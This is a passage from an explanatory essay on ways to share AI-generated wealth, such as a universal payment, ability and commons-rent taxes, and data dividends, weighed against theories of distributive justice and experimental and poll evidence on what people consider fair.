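Nayebi's fiscal model sets a target of 11% of national output, enough to pay every American adult $12,000 a year. To fund it, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation. Paying out 5% of output would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive, or 1.9 times if the public's share of AI capital income rose to a third. Nayebi's formula implies that paying every US resident $1,000 a year, about 1.1% of output, would require AI to be only 1.2 times as productive.

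Raising the public's share helps most at the start. Going from about 15% to a third lowers the figure from 5.6 to 3.2. By the same formula, going from a third to full public ownership would lower it only to about 1.6. Full public ownership might also deter investors, whose reactions the model leaves out.

The required productivity also depends heavily on costs. Nayebi assumes that operating and compliance costs use up 60% of AI income before anyone can share it. If they used up 50%, the required productivity would fall to 4.8 times, and at 75% it would rise to 7.6 times. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than their revenue, partly on future models. If costs stayed that high across the industry, there would be nothing to share, however capable the models became.

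Nayebi assumes that the public should share some of the gains, so the model can't show that Ana has a right to $12,000, or that Chen should get the same. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares 24 labour, welfare and tax policies, favours a **negative income tax**, which pays people more the further their income falls below a threshold. Suppose the government pays half the gap between a person's income and 8. Ana and Ben, who have 2 each, get 3 each, and Chen, who has 8, gets nothing. Everyone then has at least 5, the amount that counted as enough, and the scheme uses only 6 of the pool of 12. Luck egalitarians would still object that Ana and Ben get the same.

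### Taxing ability

Mulligan would tax AI systems according to their ability, because he thinks AI companies don't deserve all the income they earn from these systems. In the invented example, the builders' Shapley share was 6 of the 16 in rent, so on his view a tax could take up to 10 without taking anything they deserved.

But ability is an imperfect guide to undeserved income. Suppose two companies have equally able models, but one earns a rent of 16 while the other has cut its price to 24 and earns none. Under an ability tax both pay the same, and the second company has to raise its price. Or suppose two models are equally able, one because its builders invented a new method and the other because its builders copied more of the web. The first company deserves more of its income, but both pay the same tax.

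The government would also have to measure models' ability, probably with tests. Companies would then pay less tax if they released models that did badly on the tests but worked well for customers. Basing the tax on profits as well as ability would spare companies that earn nothing, but it would bring back the problem of companies moving their profits abroad.

### Data dividends

A **data dividend** is a payment to the public for the use of data that people produced. Governor Gavin Newsom of California supported the idea in 2019. Researchers who studied it advised against pricing each person's data. They suggested taxing companies according to how much they depended on data, using the number of users as a rough measure, and spending the money on public goods.

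The presumptive commons-rent tax, a proposal from June 2026, would depend on the AI system's ability rather than its number of users. The government would presume that a fixed share of the rent from a very capable system, perhaps half, came from data that belongs to everyone. The company could reduce that share by showing where the system's abilities came from. It would list its data, prove that it had acquired the data fairly, and run experiments to show how much each source mattered, for example by training a model without it. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules.

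In the invented example, the government would presume that 8 of the 16 in rent came from the commons. The taxable amount would fall to 4 if the company showed that it had licensed half of the data that mattered, and to almost nothing if it showed that it had licensed all of it. Unlike Sanders's bill, this tax would treat a company that bought its books better than one that pirated them. A follower of Nozick who accepts copyright should approve of that difference, but not of presuming that a company owes money until it proves otherwise.

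The tax would work less well if companies bought licences from the wrong people. If a deal like Stack Overflow's sale of programmers' answers counted as fair, the buyer would pay less tax and the programmers would get nothing. Large companies could also reduce their tax more easily than small ones because they can better afford licences and experiments, so the proposal needs special rules for small and nonprofit developers.

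Luck egalitarians object instead that a company that had licensed all its data could make enormous profits through good timing and pay almost no commons-rent tax. Ana would lose just as much as if the company had copied everything.

Sending the money to the people who produced the data wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose Chen wrote two thirds of the data that a company used, Ana wrote a third, and Ben wrote none. If the government divides the pool of 12 in proportion to what each wrote, Chen ends up with 16, Ana with 6 and Ben with 2. Chen may deserve his share as payment for his work, but he was already the richest of the three, and Ana is now 10 behind him instead of 6.

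## Comparing the verdicts with what people think is fair

Before dividing the pool of 12, most people would ask how Ana became poor and how Chen got his money. Economists study such judgments with experiments in which some people end up with unequal amounts of money and a **spectator**, who has nothing to gain, decides whether to move some of it from one person to another. The researchers vary the reason for the inequality, such as a lottery, better work or a risky choice, and see how the spectators' decisions change. The payments are real, so the decisions have consequences that survey answers don't.

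### Luck and performance

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,334 online workers for small tasks such as unscrambling sentences. They put the workers in pairs and provisionally gave one $6 and the other nothing. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians acted as spectators, and each decided the final payments for one pair. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group also judged lottery winners, but the winner lost $2 for every $1 that the loser gained.

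| Reason for the gap | Americans who equalized | Norwegians who equalized |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Lottery, with a cost of redistributing | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| One worker was more productive | 15.3% | 35.6% |

In both countries, people left a much wider gap when it came from productivity than when it came from the lottery. The average difference was about $1.20 for Americans and about $0.90 for Norwegians.

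Each spectator made only one decision, so Almås and colleagues estimated how common each view was by comparing the groups. About 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians were meritocrats, who accept gaps due to productivity but not luck. Another 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians were libertarians, who leave a lottery winner with everything. Egalitarians, who divide equally even when one worker was more productive, made up 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians. The experiment can't distinguish followers of Nozick from people who just didn't want to interfere, so the libertarian group may include both.

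Meritocrats reward productivity, which isn't the same as choice, so they may not be luck egalitarians even though the two views sound alike. The spectators didn't know whether the better worker had tried harder or was naturally quicker. A luck egalitarian would want to share the gains from natural speed, while many desert theorists would let the worker keep them. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a gifted AI researcher.

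It also can't show that people would ignore the economic damage a levy might do, because the loser always gained from redistribution, even when it cost the winner twice as much. In Dana's case, by contrast, raising the levy from one third to one half made both Ana and Dana worse off.

In real life, people rarely know how much of a gap came from luck. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* describes an experiment in which either performance or a coin flip decided who received the high earnings, and the spectators didn't know which. A meritocrat could make two mistakes, taking money from someone who had earned it or leaving an undeserved gap in place. The uncertainty pulled meritocrats towards equal shares. If voters think about AI fortunes in the same way, doubts about how much of the founders' wealth came from luck could increase support for sharing.

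### Winners and losers of the same gamble

Dworkin would let gamblers keep their winnings and bear their losses, provided they started as equals. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, tested whether people agree. Many participants looked only at people's opportunities beforehand (*ex ante*). But most favoured some redistribution after the results came in (*ex post*). This was true both of spectators and of people with their own money at stake.

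Many participants also treated gaps due to luck differently from gaps due to choice. This suggests that, among the hundred investors who each had a 2% chance of receiving 100, the two winners should share with the 98 losers, who made the same choice, but have less reason to share with someone who turned down an equally good offer. That is close to Knight's view that people are due the expected results of their choices, and it is harder on successful investors than Dworkin's view. A cash-flow tax fits it fairly well, because the government takes part of the winners' gains and refunds part of the losers' costs.

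People can also be less generous than luck egalitarians. In *Luck, Choice and Responsibility* (Möllerström, Reme and Sørensen 2015), spectators could compensate people for two independent kinds of bad luck, one controllable and one not. Some spectators equalized everything or nothing. Many others held people's choices about the controllable risk against them even when the uncontrollable risk had caused their loss.

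For example, suppose two shopkeepers can insure against fire but not against floods. Only one buys fire insurance, and then a flood ruins them both. A luck egalitarian would treat their flood losses alike, since neither could have insured against them. Many of these spectators would give less to the shopkeeper without fire insurance.

Ben gambled away 6. If a machine then took his job, luck egalitarians would say he has the same claim as Ana to compensation for that loss. Many people would probably give him less. They may think his gambling shows what sort of person he is, or that someone who refuses to protect himself shouldn't expect others to do it for him. Neither reason concerns what caused the loss of his job.

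### When people had little choice

In a large-scale experiment, Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018, *Choice and personal responsibility*) found strong evidence that people hold others responsible for nominal choices, where the options don't really differ, and for forced choices, where there is no acceptable alternative.

Vallentyne's travellers in the storm had a choice in name only, because lightning was equally likely to strike them whether they stopped or went on. Few theories of justice imply that the one who was struck should bear the loss because he chose to stop. A translator who trained in 2024 may have been in much the same position if AI threatened every other career open to her almost as much. Voters could still hold her responsible for her loss because she chose her occupation.

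This gives officials a reason to be careful with schemes that base payment on why each claimant lost a job. The officials who judge the claims, or the voters who instruct them, may blame people for choices that made no difference. Paying everyone in a shrinking occupation would avoid that mistake, though it might be less popular with people who want blame taken into account.

### Do people's intuitions favour desert?

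Brouwer and Mulligan (2024), in *Intuition about Justice*, reviewed the experiments and surveys to see whether luck egalitarianism or desertism fits them better. They think both fit better than strict equality or libertarianism. They then looked at three situations in which the two theories disagree: good option luck, good brute luck and bad brute luck. AI provides an example of each:

| Situation | Luck egalitarian | Desertist |
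|---|---|---|
| Good option luck: an investor makes a fortune from a gamble that was open to everyone but contributes little | The investor may keep the fortune | The reward should be in proportion to the contribution |
| Good brute luck: a founder with a rare inborn gift builds a valuable AI system | Share the gains that come from the gift | The founder deserves a reward for the contribution |
| Bad brute luck: machines replace two translators, one of whom had contributed much more | The same loss calls for the same compensation | The one who contributed more may deserve more |

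Brouwer and Mulligan conclude that people's intuitions are closer to desertism than to luck egalitarianism in all three situations. If so, most people would let gifted founders keep more than luck egalitarians would, but would object to investors whose gains far exceed what they contributed. Burak, for example, found that Americans object to chief executives' pay because it is out of proportion to their contribution, not because it is unequal. A tax on economic rent might therefore be more popular than a general tax on high earners.

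But the evidence in the first situation is weaker than the conclusion suggests. As Brouwer and Mulligan admit, Burak's respondents were judging real executives, whose pay reflects family background and other brute luck as well as gambles. Brouwer and Mulligan also mention experiments in which people feel more entitled to money they earned than to windfalls. These experiments don't clearly favour desert, because a luck egalitarian could also object to windfalls, since nobody controlled them.

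Brouwer and Mulligan's review sets aside Knight's version of luck egalitarianism as too close to strict equality. That is questionable, because participants in *Just Luck* favoured some sharing among gamblers while still distinguishing luck from choice. The review also leaves out bad option luck, on which Brouwer and Mulligan found too little research. So we don't know whether most people would compensate Tracy, who was burned while rescuing a neighbour, or an AI company that lost customers because it tested its product for longer. Brouwer and Mulligan had also defended desertism before they wrote the review. That doesn't make their reading wrong, but a luck egalitarian might have sorted the same studies differently.

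### A poll on public ownership

People's views on a $6 payment may not carry over to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. In June 2026, the survey firm Verasight asked a nationally representative sample of 1,690 American adults about transferring half of the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund, as Senator Sanders proposed. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 69% were in favour, and 64% when the question linked the policy to Sanders.

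Tilo doesn't quote the question or mention any version that described the costs. Wording can matter a lot. When Almås and colleagues asked their spectators whether society should aim to equalize incomes, the most common answer among Americans was complete disagreement. Yet more than half of the Americans who judged a lottery had equalized the payments. People may think of a lottery prize when they hear "the public's share of AI" and of their own savings when they hear "a 50% tax on shares."

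The 69% may include people who don't know that the plan could shrink their own savings. The experiment on redistribution costs is at most weak evidence that knowing this wouldn't change many minds, because the costs in it fell on other people and not on the spectators who made the choices.

Support might also fall if the question mentioned government control. In the same poll, 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block AI systems that it considers risky. But only 49% thought the government rather than the companies should have the final say on safety standards, and only 30% trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model is safe. The Sanders bill would give a federal commission half the votes in each company. Some people who like the yearly payment may not want the government to have that much control, and others may support the plan mainly because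 it would. A single question about the whole plan can't separate views on the payment from views on government control.

### Should luck egalitarians change their minds?

Brouwer and Mulligan think luck egalitarians must either accept people's intuitions about fairness, and so become desertists, or explain why they resist them. They call these intuitions "moralized", meaning based on particular ideas about what is good. For example, a spectator who gives more to a hard-working translator than to an idle one assumes that hard work is admirable.

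Luck egalitarians have a reason to resist paying people according to how admirable they are. The government would have to decide which lives are worth living, and citizens disagree about that. Desertists can reply that rewarding contribution doesn't require officials to judge anyone's whole life. But someone still has to decide which contributions are useful, and a woman who looks after her mother may contribute a great deal that has no market price.

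A majority can also be mistaken about justice. Americans and Norwegians judged identical cases, and Norwegians were much more likely to undo the effects of a lottery. If one principle is right for both, many people in at least one of the countries are wrong, and we can't find out which by counting opinions. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes wider differences in a global experiment that the same researchers ran with the Gallup World Poll, in which Norway and China were at opposite extremes. The idea that better performers deserve more was common in several rich Western countries, but a global fund for AI profits would also have to be justified to people who don't share that idea.

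Still, philosophers can't ignore what people think. Arneson's mountain rescue case relies on readers agreeing that the schoolchildren should come first. If most readers disagreed, he would need another argument. Experiments can show that a premise is less widely shared than a philosopher assumes. For instance, the argument that AI fortunes should be shared because they came from luck depends on the premise that lucky gains are unfair, but about three in ten Americans left the lottery winner with the whole $6. To persuade them, it would be better to argue that the companies owe a debt for the data they used, or that everyone would be safer with a stake in AI.

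Opinion has a more direct role if justice leaves part of the answer open. Brouwer and Mulligan mention a possible view that a democratic process decides what people should gain or lose by their choices. On this view, nobody could work out by argument alone whether a successful AI investor should keep half or two thirds of a prize. A vote after a fair debate would settle the question, but a poll taken before most people had heard the objections would not.

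Public support also affects whether a plan lasts. In a follow-up to the experiment by Almås and colleagues, 73% of Americans and 68% of Norwegians said that their view of fair incomes was at least moderately important to how they voted. This can defeat plans that philosophers favour, such as high taxes on inheritance. Most luck egalitarians and desertists can agree that an AI founder's children have no special claim to the fortune, since they neither chose it nor earned it, but Brouwer and Mulligan point out that such taxes are very unpopular. Mulligan suspects that parents want to leave money to their children partly because a child's prospects now depend so heavily on what the parents provide. If he is right, a heavy tax on inherited AI shares would be more likely to survive an election once the government had used some of the money to give other children a good start.
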